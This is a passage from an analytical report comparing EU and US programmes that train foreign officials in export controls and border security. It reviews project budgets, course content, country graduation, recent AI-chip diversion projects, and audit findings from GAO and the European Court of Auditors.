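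The revision keeps the four questions and adds three considerations. "For whom" covers companies and researchers, who can also use the method, for example to persuade senior managers to pay for a compliance programme. "When" covers a country's economic development and political agenda, and "where" covers factors such as regional threats and membership of a customs union. For example, a small country in a customs union with a large neighbour may need to agree with that neighbour on who checks goods at the union's outer border.

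The longer list of reasons gives officials more arguments to put to a reluctant minister, but it could also make the EU's advice harder to trust. A country that accepts the need to keep centrifuge parts from terrorists may be less willing to adopt rules that protect others' technological lead. The group acknowledges that the idea of economic security has encouraged protectionism.

### What four projects have reported

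The table shows four recent EU P2P projects. The EU's online descriptions give no budget for projects 64 and 90.

| Project | Partners | Dates | Budget | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 22, from Albania to Viet Nam | October 2017 – January 2023 | – | Expertise France |
| 89 | 9 in the Middle East | January 2022 – June 2025 | €2 million | BAFA |
| 90 | 9 in South-East Asia | December 2021 – December 2024 | – | Expertise France |
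| 103 | 51 worldwide | December 2023 – December 2026 | €6 million | Expertise France |

The clearest results are new laws and control lists. Under project 90, Laos adopted its first law on dual-use trade in December 2023, although it still had to draft the detailed rules. The European Union reports that under project 103, Moldova updated its legislation and Morocco completed its legal framework and now applies it. The European Commission's *EU P2P Export Control Programme for Dual-use Goods* (2025) reports that "some" partners in project 89 adopted control lists that match the EU's, but doesn't name them.

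Other results are less concrete. Project 90 raised awareness in Thailand and Cambodia, and resumed activities in Indonesia after a break of several years. Thailand has since identified which of its companies trade in dual-use goods, which a licensing office needs to know before it can do much else. The EU also reports that all members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations are developing control frameworks, but their situations differ greatly. Singapore, for example, has had a law on strategic goods since 2002. The EU still lists the achievements of project 64, which ended almost four years ago, as "expected".

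The published results are good evidence that the programme helps countries write export-control rules, but weak evidence that those countries enforce them. Project 90 supported enforcement in Malaysia and the Philippines, and Morocco says it applies its new framework. However, none of these reports gives the number of licences refused, shipments seized or exporters prosecuted, so it is unclear whether any of these countries has stopped a suspect shipment. Governments may keep such cases secret, and three years is a short time to pass a law and convict someone under it.

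The budgets are probably too small for much more. Project 103 has about €118,000 for each place on its list, or roughly €39,000 a year, a small fraction of the budget of a single Twinning project. That yearly average would not pay for a resident adviser in each country. Some partners will get more than the average, and others will get little beyond a regional workshop.

### Arms exports

BAFA has run a parallel EU programme on conventional arms exports since 2009. It promotes the EU's common criteria for deciding whether to allow an arms sale, and its sixth phase had 24 partner countries, including all six in the Western Balkans. An earlier phase spread its help thinly. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2018/101* (2018) provided €1.3 million for up to eight regional workshops, up to seven study visits and ten days of individual assistance, shared among 24 countries.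 It also required BAFA, which had provided the training, to assess each beneficiary. The EU has since renewed the programme until 2028, according to the *Implementation Progress Report 2025* (2025) from the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service. BAFA and Expertise France have a further €3.1 million for work on the Arms Trade Treaty, which sets global standards for the arms trade. At a meeting on that work in August 2024, speakers from Benin, the Philippines and Romania agreed that it needed long-term performance indicators, according to the Council of the European Union's *Twenty-Seventh Annual Report* (2026) on arms exports. They named elections, staff rotation and political setbacks as common reasons progress does not last.

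## How does the US program train licensing and enforcement officials?

The United States trains foreign officials mainly through EXBS, the State Department's export-control and border-security program. Like EU P2P, it helps governments write control laws, license exports and stop suspect shipments. EXBS has more money than P2P, buys equipment as well as training, and has a formal end point, called graduation, when a country's controls meet international standards and its aid stops. Graduation does not admit a country to any organization, but many of the early partners were also candidates for the European Union.

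### Origins and money

EXBS began with the former Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, according to its 2008 brochure. The Soviet collapse had left weapons materials and arms factories in new states with untested customs services. The attacks of September 2001 and the exposure of A. Q. Khan's smuggling network in 2003 made US officials worry about traders and ports elsewhere too. By the end of 2008, the program had worked with more than sixty countries.

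The program's legal basis is Chapter IX of Part II of the Foreign Assistance Act of 1961, the main US law on foreign aid, according to *Export Control Assistance*, a 2004 White House budget-office review that officials later updated. The money comes from an account that also pays for counter-terrorism and mine clearance. Each year the State Department asks Congress for a total and shows how much it wants for each country. A partner's aid therefore depends on a yearly decision in Washington, whereas the EU sets IPA's budget for seven years at a time.

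EXBS had about $175 million for fiscal years 2003 to 2006, or roughly $44 million a year, according to *Nonproliferation* (2007) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Spread over 56 countries, that is about $780,000 per country per year, well over ten times the average under the EU's current global project. But the American money also paid for X-ray vans and other equipment.

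Two smaller American programmes did related work in the same four years. The Energy Department spent about $30 million helping countries build export controls, and the Defense Department spent $29 million, mostly in the former Soviet Union and the Balkans.

### Five areas of work

EXBS divides its help into five areas, which it calls pillars:

- laws and regulations, where advisers help governments write and apply export-control laws that match international standards;
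- licensing, where officials get training, equipment and software for handling applications;
- enforcement, which covers better border posts and training for the customs officers, border guards and police who look for smuggled goods;
- cooperation between government and industry, so that firms know the rules and officials know the firms;
- coordination between agencies, through joint working groups, task forces and licensing software.

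Work with industry matters most for intangible technology transfers, such as emailed drawings. Coordination between agencies addresses the mistrust that EU trainers also encountered.

EXBS also pays for regional and global conferences that bring governments together, including one series on export controls and another on transhipment, the transfer of goods from one ship or aircraft to another on the way to their destination. The ninth export-control conference took place in 2008 in Croatia, then an EU candidate.

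### Choosing a country and planning its aid

One example is Estonia, a former Soviet republic that graduated from the program in fiscal year 2006. Under the rules of the early 2000s, the State Department would first have asked whether Estonia's export and border controls were weak, and whether the country produced, supplied or lay on a transit route for sensitive goods. It would also have asked whether the government could and would fix the problems without American help.

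The department then ranked partners by the danger that weapons or their components might come from them or through them. It used five risk categories:

1. countries that could be a source of weapons of mass destruction, because they can produce them or probably hold stocks;
2. countries that make dual-use items related to such weapons;
3. significant transit or transhipment routes for the weapons and related items;
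4. producers of advanced conventional weapons, including shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles, and of related dual-use items;
5. countries that pose a smaller transit risk, or that might pass on stocks of munitions.

Estonia would most likely have fallen under the third or fifth category, because Russian goods can leave through its ports. A country can belong to several categories, and two of the countries GAO studied belonged to all five. GAO also found that the department had not analysed every partner and could not document how it reached its ratings.

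These categories describe what a country makes or ships. The department considered the quality of a country's controls separately. The Energy Department combined the two in its own scheme, which made it easy to identify a country with a large industry and no controls.

Spending did not follow risk very closely. The three American programmes spent $234 million between 2003 and 2006, but only about $9 million (4%) of that in seven countries where Khan's network had reportedly operated. Turkey received the most of the seven, followed by Pakistan. The total may be low partly because two of the others, Singapore and South Korea, could afford their own controls.

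After choosing a country, the department needed to know what was wrong with that country's controls. From 2003 it used evaluations by an outside assessor, the University of Georgia's Center for International Trade and Security, which was to repeat them every other year. The first round served as a baseline. But EXBS had been spending money since at least fiscal year 2000, so the baseline probably came too late to show what its earliest partners' controls were like before the aid.

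The State Department built the university's recommendations into a yearly plan for each country. By 2007 the official responsible for a country led a meeting with other agencies to consider the threat, the gaps in the country's controls and how much aid it could absorb. For example, a licensing office with three staff can't send them to a course every month and still issue licences. A working group that included the Defense, Energy, Commerce and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies then checked the plan for duplication, and an under secretary approved the money.

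Partner governments have less say in the US program than in Twinning, where a ministry asks for help and helps choose who provides it. The State Department chooses partner countries based on the danger they pose to the United States, but it needs their cooperation. Some governments sign an agreement on the terms of the aid, and the department's managers can recommend withholding money or spending it elsewhere if a government shows little commitment.

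### Who does the teaching

The State Department leaves most of the teaching to others. The Commerce Department, which licenses American exports of dual-use goods, runs workshops on law and licensing. The Energy Department teaches inspectors to recognise nuclear-related goods, and Homeland Security provides customs officers and investigators as instructors. Foreign officials therefore learn from people who do similar jobs, as in Twinning, but usually in short courses rather than from a colleague who stays for two years.

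Relying on other agencies proved slow. In 2002 GAO noted that some were not spending the money as fast as they received it. In 2003 the State Department hired two contractors, which competed for each piece of work. They handled 22% of the programme's funding that year and 52% in 2004. The department reported faster deliveries at first and aimed to cut the average delivery time by two months every year, but it later stopped tracking the average.

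More recently the department has invited universities, think tanks, non-profit organisations and companies to bid for projects. Companies may take part only if they give up their profit. The department uses cooperative agreements, a form of grant that lets it approve the curriculum, the instructors and the plan for measuring results.

### What a licensing officer learns

A new licensing officer might start with a two-week course in the United States. In 2023 the State Department offered up to $1.5 million to an organisation that would run one or two such courses, according to its *Security & Strategic Trade Management Academy*. If there were two courses, each would take up to 30 officials. If both were full and the department spent the full amount, each place would cost about $25,000, including flights, hotel and meals.

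Officials first get an overview of licensing, policy and enforcement, along with the treaties and supplier groups behind the control lists. They then study harder subjects, such as catch-all controls, intangible technology transfer, transit and brokering (arranging deals between buyers and sellers in other countries). Instructors also cover United Nations and American sanctions on countries such as North Korea and Iran, and the internal compliance programmes that companies use to check their own exports. Teaching methods include case studies, simulations and exercises.

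The department's stated aim for the two-week course is the modest one of giving participants an overall understanding of the subject and of the options for putting controls into practice. Two weeks is enough to learn what questions to ask, but a general course for 30 people from many countries can hardly teach the engineering needed to classify a lathe.

The department and its embassies choose the participants and carry out any vetting. This could help with the "over-trained" officials whom EU organisers kept meeting, because an embassy can refuse to send the same person twice. The embassy would need good records of who has attended, and it might still favour English speakers or people its diplomats already know.

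Other courses are narrower. EXBS held an advanced workshop on regulations with Pakistani officials in July 2006, and a contractor ran a forum on the rules' technical side two months later. The Commerce Department has also taught licensing in Washington, including to Malaysian officials in 2007.

### What a customs officer learns

Customs officers have to recognise controlled goods, a skill trainers call commodity identification. This is difficult because a valve for a uranium plant can look much like a valve for a dairy. The Energy Department taught Turkish inspectors to identify nuclear-related items in March 2004 and again in September 2005. It gave similar courses in Pakistan, Singapore and South Korea.

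Officers also learn to search cargo at airports, seaports, land borders and railways, and to use the scanners and other detection equipment the programme supplies. In 2008 EXBS counted nearly 100 kinds of training and other activities across its five areas.

Investigators take different courses, in which US Immigration and Customs Enforcement teaches foreign agencies how to investigate suspects, keep them under surveillance, work undercover and intercept shipments. EU P2P's standard material has little on investigations, so the American courses fill a gap.

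Some customs officers now spend their time analysing data and rarely inspect cargo. A 2023 State Department notice, *Advancing Existing Baltics IT Tools for Customs*, offered $234,074 for software and training in Latvia or Estonia. Analysts would use the software to combine data from sources such as customs forms, cargo tax documents and border-crossing records. They would screen the companies against sanctions lists and look for signs of fraud.

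They would also match customs codes to controlled goods. Customs services classify goods to charge duty, so the same code may cover a lathe that needs a licence and one that doesn't. An analyst therefore also has to look for other clues, such as a new trading company that suddenly buys machine tools worth millions.

The department wanted at least one course in person, followed by online training and mentoring. It also required that the customs service be able to run the software itself, without paying subscription fees after the project. This was sensible, because a customs service that cannot afford the fees would lose the tool when the aid ends.

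In 2026 the State Department offered $5.9 million for a project that includes a smartphone app to help frontline officers identify controlled goods (*Data Analytics & AI to Counter Global Diversion*, 2026). An app could help an officer at a small port who sees a suspect machine once a year, but she would still need someone to confirm the answer before she held up a valuable shipment.

### Graduation and return

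The State Department ends a country's EXBS aid once the country has built and begun using a control system that meets international standards. The White House recorded twelve countries that had graduated from the program, all of which joined the European Union in 2004 or 2007.

| Fiscal year of graduation | Countries | Joined the EU |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland | May 2004 |
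| 2005 | Bulgaria, Romania | January 2007 |
| 2006 | Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovenia | May 2004 |
| 2007 | Cyprus, Malta, Slovakia | May 2004 |

The White House's entry lists all twelve graduations as occurring "by the end of FY 2006" (30 September 2006), but also dates the last three to fiscal year 2007. If the later dates are right, only nine countries had graduated in time, still more than the programme had planned.

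The dates also show that the EU and the United States did not reach their decisions together. Bulgaria and Romania graduated from EXBS more than a year before they joined the EU. Estonia and six others graduated more than a year after joining, so the United States was still helping them when the EU admitted them. All twelve also had EU money to prepare for membership, so it is hard to credit EXBS alone.

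Progress elsewhere was slower. In 2004 the department reported substantial progress in the Balkans and in nine countries, including Cyprus, Malta, Ukraine, Moldova, Jordan, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates. Of the nine, only Cyprus and Malta were among the twelve graduates.

Bulgaria, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Malta had graduated from the programme but were back on its list of countries for 2019, according to DevelopmentAid's *Export Controls and Related Border Security Program FY2019* (2019). The 2023 offer of software to Latvia or Estonia followed Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which had made it urgent to stop Russian buyers from getting Western technology through Baltic ports.

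The State Department said that Baltic customs services collected large amounts of trade data but many lacked the tools to analyse it. Estonia may well have met the standards of 2006, when few people expected its customs officers to search for sanctions evasion on this scale. A certificate of readiness can therefore become outdated through no fault of the state that earned it.

The six Western Balkan countries, all in line for EU membership, still receive EXBS aid. In 2023 the State Department offered $400,000 for a two-year project covering all six (*Addressing WB6 Trade and Security Gaps*), or about $33,000 per country per year. It offered more than twice as much, $888,889, for a border management academy in North Africa (*N. AF Border Management Academy*).

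### A new bureau and new priorities

Until July 2025, EXBS belonged to the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation. The department then merged that bureau with its arms control bureau to form the Bureau of Arms Control and Nonproliferation. DiNanno (2026), the under secretary in charge, argued in his Senate testimony, *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department*, that the merger was "long overdue" because the two bureaus had often been at odds.

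EXBS still invites bids after the merger, but its priorities have changed. In 2008 it described its task as stopping the spread of weapons of mass destruction and conventional arms. Its recent projects are still partly about weapons, but several explicitly aim to keep advanced technology from China. The table shows six projects the department advertised in 2025 and 2026.

| Year | Subject | Where | Amount offered |
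|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Keeping advanced technology from China | Key economies in technology supply chains | up to $5.9 million |
| 2025 | Intangible technology transfer | Ukraine | $0.3 million |
| 2026 | Laws, company compliance and enforcement | Cambodia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Taiwan, Türkiye, Ukraine | $2.4 million |
| 2026 | Diversion of technology to China | Gulf states, the Americas, South-East Asia, Mongolia | $4.0 million |
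| 2026 | Critical minerals | Producers and transit states worldwide | $5.4 million |
| 2026 | Trade data and the smartphone app | Worldwide | $5.9 million |

The four 2026 projects total about $17.8 million. This is a minimum for the programme's current funding because it covers only work for which the department invited outside bids that summer.

The minerals project covers investment screening as well as traditional export controls, according to the State Department's *Export Controls and Investment Screening for Critical Minerals Supply Chain* (2026). In this screening, a government checks foreign purchases of sensitive companies or mines. A state with good licensing officers can still lose a technology if a foreign buyer acquires the company that has it.

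Another State Department office offered up to $50 million for similar work in 2026 through its *Pax Silica Artificial Intelligence Assistance Project*, nearly three times as much as the four EXBS projects together. Pax Silica is an American-led group of countries that want to secure the supply chains for AI. The money would pay for customs software and training, first in Panama and then in other partner countries. The office wants a baseline assessment and plans to follow up with participants six and twelve months after the project ends.

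### AI models, chips and licences

The 2025 project on China, described in the State Department's *Impeding MCF Through STCs* (2025), has two parts. MCF stands for "military-civil fusion", China's policy of using civilian technology and companies to strengthen its armed forces. One part would train foreign export-control authorities, and the other would train companies that develop AI models, advanced chips or quantum technology to recognise when buyers or partners have ties to the Chinese Communist Party. Each part could receive up to $2.96 million, according to GrantExec's *Impeding MCF Through STCs*.

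EXBS has long worked with industry, but AI developers are an unusual audience because their model weights can be stolen without passing through customs. Training their staff to screen customers and research partners would help against buyers who hide their identities, but much less against hackers.

The department confirmed to applicants that wealthy countries, including Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and the richer EU members, were eligible, according to Sweetspot's *Impeding MCF Through STCs*. Applicants had to identify a gap in a country's abilities, and the department encouraged those governments to contribute expertise or resources.

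The State Department's *EXBS Legal & Regulatory Support* (2026), a project on laws and enforcement, also covers Taiwan. Its factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips, and the department fears that smuggling networks will obtain them by exploiting gaps in Taiwan's supply-chain, financial and logistics controls. The project offers fairly conventional remedies: better rules, stronger compliance by companies and more use of data in enforcement. If the department divided the $2.4 million equally, each of the six places would get about $400,000, which is tiny compared with the value of the chips.

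The Gulf project departs further from EXBS's traditional approach of training officials to meet international standards. It would help the six Arab monarchies of the Gulf Cooperation Council to "implement U.S. AI license conditions" and stop the diversion of American technology, according to Grantable's *Strengthening U.S. Advanced Technology Protection from Chinese Diversion*. Gulf officials would learn to apply the conditions that the United States can attach to export licenses for AI chips, such as limits on who may use them. The reward is also more concrete, since a government that enforces the conditions well has a better case for receiving more chips. The department planned to start the work on 1 October 2026, according to Sweetspot's *Strengthening U.S. Advanced Technology Protection from Chinese Diversion* (2026).

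Ukraine's problem is more like that of the emailed drawings. Since the 2022 invasion, its engineers have quickly developed new weapons and dual-use technology that foreign companies and governments want. The 2025 project would teach up to 60 research organisations how to protect sensitive knowledge, according to HigherGov's *Ukraine Capacity in Intangible Technology Controls*. It would also help officials judge what a foreign partner intends to do with the knowledge, and show enforcement agencies how to investigate violations. The two-year budget was $345,338, which is less than $6,000 for each of 60 organisations even if all of it were spent on them. That might buy each one a workshop and some written guidance.

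Ukraine is also an EU candidate, so it has to align its rules with the EU regulation while American trainers teach its researchers how to comply. US and EU rules overlap considerably, but they differ on points such as the American "deemed export". Officials in Kyiv have to make sure that laboratories don't receive conflicting instructions.

These projects would do little to vet staff or secure computer networks. The State Department has funded that work separately. The *FY24 CMET NOFO*, a funding notice for fiscal year 2024, covers personnel management, cybersecurity, security equipment and help for universities that want to vet students and staff in sensitive fields. A country that needed both export controls and protective security would therefore have to deal with at least two American programmes, each with its own priorities and applications.

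## What have audits and evaluations found?

In 2004 the White House budget office rated the EXBS programme "Effective", but in 2007 GAO concluded that the effect of American export-control aid was uncertain because the agencies did not consistently assess it.

The budget office looked mainly at how the State Department planned and managed the programme, while GAO looked mainly for evidence of what had changed in the countries that received the money. The same distinction matters for EU aid, where European auditors generally found that projects delivered what the contracts promised but were less sure that the results lasted.

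### Two verdicts on EXBS

The White House reviewers answered 25 questions in four groups. EXBS scored 100% in three groups (purpose and design, planning, and management) and 80% in the fourth, results. Only five questions concerned results. The others covered, for example, whether the programme had a clear purpose, committed its money on time and held its managers to account. Much of the evidence came from the State Department itself, including its strategic plans, operating procedures and requests to Congress.

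The evidence behind the 80% was fairly thin. The reviewers cited the department's own performance plan, in which it had rated its work "above target", as evidence of progress towards long-term and yearly goals. They noted under efficiency that the new contractors answered requests from the field faster. The main outside evidence was a University of Georgia assessment, which the reviewers found encouraging because many countries had made considerable progress.

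The remaining question was how EXBS compared with similar programmes. The reviewers answered that none existed and gave EXBS no points for the question, which accounts for the 20% missing from the published breakdown. The lack of a comparison seems to be the only reason EXBS lost points. Three years later, GAO found a comparable export-control programme at the Energy Department.

GAO's audit ran from September 2006 to August 2007 and covered the State, Energy and Defense programmes, which together gave $234 million to 66 countries in fiscal years 2003 to 2006. The auditors concentrated on the seven countries where A. Q. Khan's network had reportedly operated, but did not visit them because the State Department cited diplomatic sensitivities. They contacted the seven embassies in Washington, but only Singapore's government replied. One country had accepted EXBS aid on condition that American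 agencies never mentioned it in public. GAO could therefore check the State Department's paperwork but had little direct evidence of how foreign officials did their jobs.

The programme's strategic plan contained no risk analysis for 11 of the 56 EXBS countries. The State Department replied that the plan listed only countries for which it was then requesting money, and that nine of the 11 had already graduated. That is plausible, since nine countries had graduated by the end of fiscal year 2006. GAO was not persuaded, because the list included at least one country that had received no EXBS money in those years and left out at least four that had.

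The ratings of the other 45 countries were undocumented. The department answered that the plan itself was a form of documentation, since it put each country in a risk category, but a list of ratings does not explain how anyone arrived at them.

### How many countries did the department assess?

GAO gave conflicting figures for the share of EXBS countries with assessments. In its summary, it wrote that the State Department had not assessed about 60% of them. In the main text, it wrote that the department had received assessments of 34 countries, which it also called about 60%. The count supports the main text, because 34 out of 56 is 61%, which leaves 22 countries without assessments.

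GAO seems to have made the same mistake about the countries it studied most closely, six of which received EXBS aid. According to the summary, two of the six had no assessment, but according to the main text, contractors had assessed only two, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. The summary therefore makes the department's record look worse than it was for the programme as a whole and better than it was for the six countries.

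The State Department replied that it had assessed all six through an older questionnaire, desk studies of public information, or visits by officials from several agencies. It said it had sent outside assessors first to the countries that had been in the programme longest, partly to see whether any were ready to graduate and partly because sending them to new partners seemed expensive and possibly intrusive. This was a reasonable way to decide on graduation, but it left the newest partners without an early outside assessment.

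More seriously, State Department officials told GAO that none of the 34 assessments contained baseline data, because the department had not required it in the contract. The White House reviewers had credited EXBS with a baseline from 2003, so either they were mistaken or the department did not have the figures needed to use it. The department later said it had obtained the missing data in December 2006. GAO answered that it had seen no evidence of this and that the responsible official had told it otherwise.

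Even with baseline data, the assessments would not have shown whether the training worked. They described a country's laws, licensing and enforcement and identified weaknesses, but did not examine how far American courses had helped to correct those weaknesses. Federal guidance on training calls for that kind of evaluation.

The Energy Department kept better records with much less money.

| | State Department (EXBS) | Energy Department |
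|---|---|---|
| Funding, fiscal years 2003–2006 | about $175 million | about $30 million |
| Countries | 56 | 47 (45 in some passages) |
| Countries assessed | 34 | all |
| Baseline data | no | yes |
| Yearly updates | no | yes, except for Uzbekistan |
| Progress since earlier aid | not measured | assessed in the plans GAO reviewed |

Energy Department officials wrote 34 country plans, one of which covered 15 EU members. They had stopped updating the plan for Uzbekistan because its government no longer cooperated with the United States. GAO did not judge the quality of the plans, and Energy was assessing its own programme. The plans are therefore good evidence that a small programme can carry out yearly assessments, but not that Energy's courses worked better than the State Department's. The Defense Department's programme made no assessments.

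The State Department partly accepted GAO's recommendations. It promised clear rules on when to assess and reassess each country, and said it would document all its risk analyses in one place. According to a later update to the White House review, EXBS expected to receive 3 full and 21 partial assessments in 2007 and 2008.

### Counting enforcement

State and Energy officials told GAO that they could not systematically show that their aid had caused improvements, because foreign governments make their own laws and may have other reasons for changing them. But they could point to changes that followed the aid. Pakistan passed an export-control law in 2004 and lengthened its control list in 2006, after consultations with EXBS. Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates drafted laws. Singapore amended its control list to match those of all the supplier groups.

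Most of these examples are laws and control lists. The clearest example of enforcement came from South Korea, which reported that Energy's training had led to several high-level investigations of illegal transfers. Investigations are a more valuable result than another control list, but GAO heard about South Korea's report from Energy officials, who had an interest in passing it on.

Enforcement actions are also hard to count. GAO asked American agencies how many of their enforcement actions concerned nuclear proliferation, and most could not give a reliable figure. The FBI supplied two conflicting sets of statistics. Customs officials searched their seizure records for keywords, but this missed dual-use goods, which had no category of their own.

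The Commerce Department gave an example in which two firms illegally export the same kind of aluminium bar, which is on the control list because of its nuclear uses. One buyer makes parts for fighter aircraft and the other makes centrifuge rotors. Commerce asked whether both cases should count as nuclear proliferation or only the second. An agency can choose either rule, but it has to apply the same one every year for its figures to be comparable.

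In September 2007 American customs added a code for nuclear proliferation to its seizure records, so that officers could label a case when they opened it. A donor could address part of the problem by asking a new licensing office and customs service to record refusals, seizures and prosecutions in a similar way from the start, which would probably cost less than a single training course.

### Early results of Twinning

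The European Court of Auditors examined Twinning in 2003 and found that the objectives of the first wave of projects were "often unrealistic". The Court thought it too optimistic to expect one project, lasting 18 months on average, to produce an efficient, self-sustaining organisation. The EU's enlargement newsletter summed up the audit in May 2003, reporting that Twinning had not met expectations.

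National audit offices that took part in Twinning were more positive about their own projects. A later guide on the European Court of Auditors' website reports that the offices achieved almost all their mandatory results, though some needed a second project to finish the work. Bulgaria's audit office started its project 11 months late because parliament first had to adopt a new audit law. The partners cancelled some activities and lost several visiting experts, but they met their objectives. The EU delegation later praised the project as one of the country's best.

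Cooper and Johansen, two officials from British and Danish civil-service schools, also reviewed Twinning in early 2003. In *An Evaluation of Completed Twinning Projects* (2003), they reported that people involved in the first projects commonly put their success rate at around 25%, measured by the results the contracts guaranteed. But everyone they consulted thought Twinning had made a significant contribution, and one interviewee called it a "finishing school for EU membership". Interviewees described benefits the contracts had not promised, including better telephone manners and ministries that came to see the need to talk to one another.

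Cooper and Johansen had little time or money for their review and did not examine any projects themselves. They relied on earlier reports, a questionnaire and interviews with officials who managed Twinning or benefited from it. Cooper and Johansen called such informal success rates neither very accurate nor very consistent. They recommended waiting until about six months after the resident advisers had left before doing a full evaluation.

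The European Commission's *Second Generation Twinning* (2004), prepared by a consortium of outside evaluators called EMS, gives more systematic figures. It compiles ratings of 86 projects from the budget years 1999 to 2002, when about 300 were running at once. It also draws on interviews with about 30 local evaluators in eight of the ten Central and Eastern European candidates. The table shows the share of projects rated positively, for the whole sample and for justice and home affairs, which includes police, borders and courts.

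| Criterion | Question | All fields | Justice and home affairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Did the project address an accession priority? | 91% | – |
| Efficiency | Did it turn money and time into results well? | 58% | 59% |
| Effectiveness | Did it meet its objectives, or look likely to? | 59% | 83% |
| Impact | Did it have wider effects? | 62% | 59% |
| Sustainability | Would the results last? | 55% | 53% |

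The high score for relevance means little, because the EU chose projects from a list of accession priorities. Without the relevance score, the average is 58%, so about four in ten ratings were negative. The percentages for justice and home affairs are consistent with 17 projects, so one project can change them by about six points. They may also be slightly too low, because the evaluators seem to have counted unrated projects in the figures for individual fields but not in the overall figures.

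Many of the ratings were forecasts, because the 28 projects from 1999 were the only group in which every project was finished or nearly finished. For newer projects, evaluators tended to estimate whether the results would last from how smoothly the work was going. When they looked again in November 2003, they were generally more optimistic, and several thought that Twinning shows its full results only some time after it ends. That may well be true, but they were revising their own forecasts.

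The success figures for Twinning, 25% for early projects and 59% for later ones, measure different things. The first is a rough estimate of how often projects achieved guaranteed results, while the second is the share of projects that evaluators thought had met their objectives or probably would. Twinning very likely improved, since officials had learned to write more realistic contracts, but these figures don't show by how much.

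The evaluation still found Twinning's overall performance satisfactory. Its main argument was that private consultants lacked the necessary knowledge of EU law, so candidates could not have progressed as they did without help from member-state officials. This is plausible for work that only governments carry out, such as border control under the Schengen rules. However, the evaluation did not compare candidates that had Twinning with similar ones that did not.

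### The Western Balkans after 2007

Twelve years later, EU auditors found much the same pattern in the next group of candidates. The European Court of Auditors' *EU pre-accession assistance for strengthening administrative capacity in the Western Balkans* (2016) covers six countries that received €5.1 billion through IPA between 2007 and 2014. The auditors concentrated on the rule of law, including police forces, prosecutors and courts, and on public administration, including the management of public money.

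| Area | EU contracts | Projects examined | Value examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of law | €485 million | 29 | €60 million |
| Public administration | €417 million | 23 | €49 million |
| Regional programmes | €1,160 million | 3 | €330 million |

The auditors examined about 12% of the national spending in the two areas. They relied mainly on eight of the Court's earlier reports and five evaluations, and filled the gaps with new work between March and December 2015. The earlier reports included separate audits of Montenegro and of what is now North Macedonia, so the regional audit's findings are not independent of those two audits.

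Projects generally delivered the outputs in their contracts, such as a training programme or a draft law, but the results were only "partly sustainable". The Brussels Times' *EU auditors* puts the share of projects with lasting results at about half, which would be roughly 26 of the 52 national projects. That is close to the 55% that evaluators forecast for Twinning in 2004, although the auditors and evaluators used different methods and looked at different kinds of project.

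The auditors nevertheless called the aid "broadly effective". This seems generous if about half the projects in a programme meant to build lasting capacity did not do so. The auditors attributed many of the failures to the national authorities. Istvan Szabolcs Fazakas, the Court member responsible for the audit, blamed a lack of commitment in the region but thought the Commission could also have done more, according to PF International's *€1bn EU integration funding to Western Balkans only “partly effective”* (2016).

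The Commission often set objectives too broad to measure. Montenegro and Serbia were exceptions because they had begun accession negotiations and the Commission had given them clear targets on the rule of law. Missing those targets could block the talks. The regional programmes also had fairly specific targets, but these did not guarantee results. The Regional Cooperation Council, through which the six governments work together, had no significant effect on the ground during the period.

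The Commission did not consistently apply strict conditions. Exit's *Audit of EU Assistance Programs in Albania Critical about Performance* reports that this contributed to the failure of a justice project in Tirana. The Albanian part of the audit covered 15 projects worth about €33.5 million, including long-running missions to help the police and the courts.

### Laws came before enforcement

Evaluators in Central and Eastern Europe also found that changing laws was often easier than building the offices that apply them. In interviews for the European Commission's 2004 evaluation, the Bulgarian team said that the "paper exercise" was nearly over and that the real test would be whether the authorities could enforce the new rules on agriculture and the environment. The American examples from Pakistan, Malaysia and Singapore fit this pattern, because most were laws and lists.

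Laws come before enforcement because a few lawyers can draft a statute with help from abroad and parliament can pass it in a day, while enforcing it takes inspectors, equipment and cooperation between ministries for years afterwards. The gap between legislation and enforcement may also look larger than it is, because an evaluator can read a new law in an afternoon but may have to wait years for the first prosecution.

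### Borders, budgets and courts

Technical fields often did better than courts, but the evidence is mixed. In the 2004 evaluation, justice and home affairs had the best score for meeting objectives. The evaluators thought this was because the tasks were clear. The Schengen rules, for example, set out in detail how a country must guard its borders, which left advisers and border-police chiefs little to disagree about. Projects to train judges were in the same field, but their success varied and depended heavily on local commitment.

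Financial control also did well, with four out of five projects rated likely to last. Reform of the public administration as a whole did badly. The evaluators considered only one of the three projects in the sample relevant. They thought Twinning struggled where EU law was vague and left governments to choose their own policy.

The European Court of Auditors found that many public administration projects in the Western Balkans produced lasting results, while rule-of-law projects had more trouble. The auditors counted public finance as part of public administration, which may explain some of the difference. The EU had also spent relatively little in the hardest areas of the rule of law, including public prosecution and the fight against corruption and organised crime.

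Together, the two studies suggest that how clearly a task is defined matters more than which ministry carries it out. Neither had a separate category for export controls. Classifying a lathe against a published threshold is probably more like border control, because officials have clear rules to follow, while prosecuting a politically connected exporter is more like court reform. The 2004 evaluators named customs among the fields where candidates had planned their accession work fairly well, but they gave it no separate score.

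### Staff and training

Evaluators often blamed disappointing results on candidates' lack of commitment, most often citing ministries that had not assigned enough people to the project. In Romania, a resident adviser had to calculate the cost of applying EU environmental law largely by himself because the unit meant to work with him was too weak. He was under pressure to finish the estimates for the Commission, and the evaluators feared that Romanian officials would not learn how to do the work.

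Some ministries had agreed to twinning without understanding what it involved. Cooper and Johansen explain that candidates were used to consultants, who did work for officials. Twinning gave those officials more work, which shocked many. A few advisers also had to overcome suspicions that they were spies for the Commission. Cooper and Johansen recommended explaining a candidate's obligations earlier and attaching stricter conditions to the aid.

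Advisers seldom checked what officials had learned. According to the European Commission's evaluation, many projects had no formal test of skills and did not clearly state what participants should know by the end. Some projects did offer accredited training, including a Slovenian police project and a drugs project in which Slovak social workers gained accreditation at the level of their French counterparts. The evaluators recommended that every team include a training specialist, since an experienced customs officer is not necessarily a good teacher.

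The evaluation is weaker on what happened to trained staff later. The evaluators acknowledged that they could not know whether a government would keep paying for staff and equipment if it made that decision after the project ended. The European Court of Auditors later found that insufficient budgets and staffing, poor coordination and a lack of political will to reform institutions had made rule-of-law projects in the Western Balkans less likely to last.

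### When ministers lose interest

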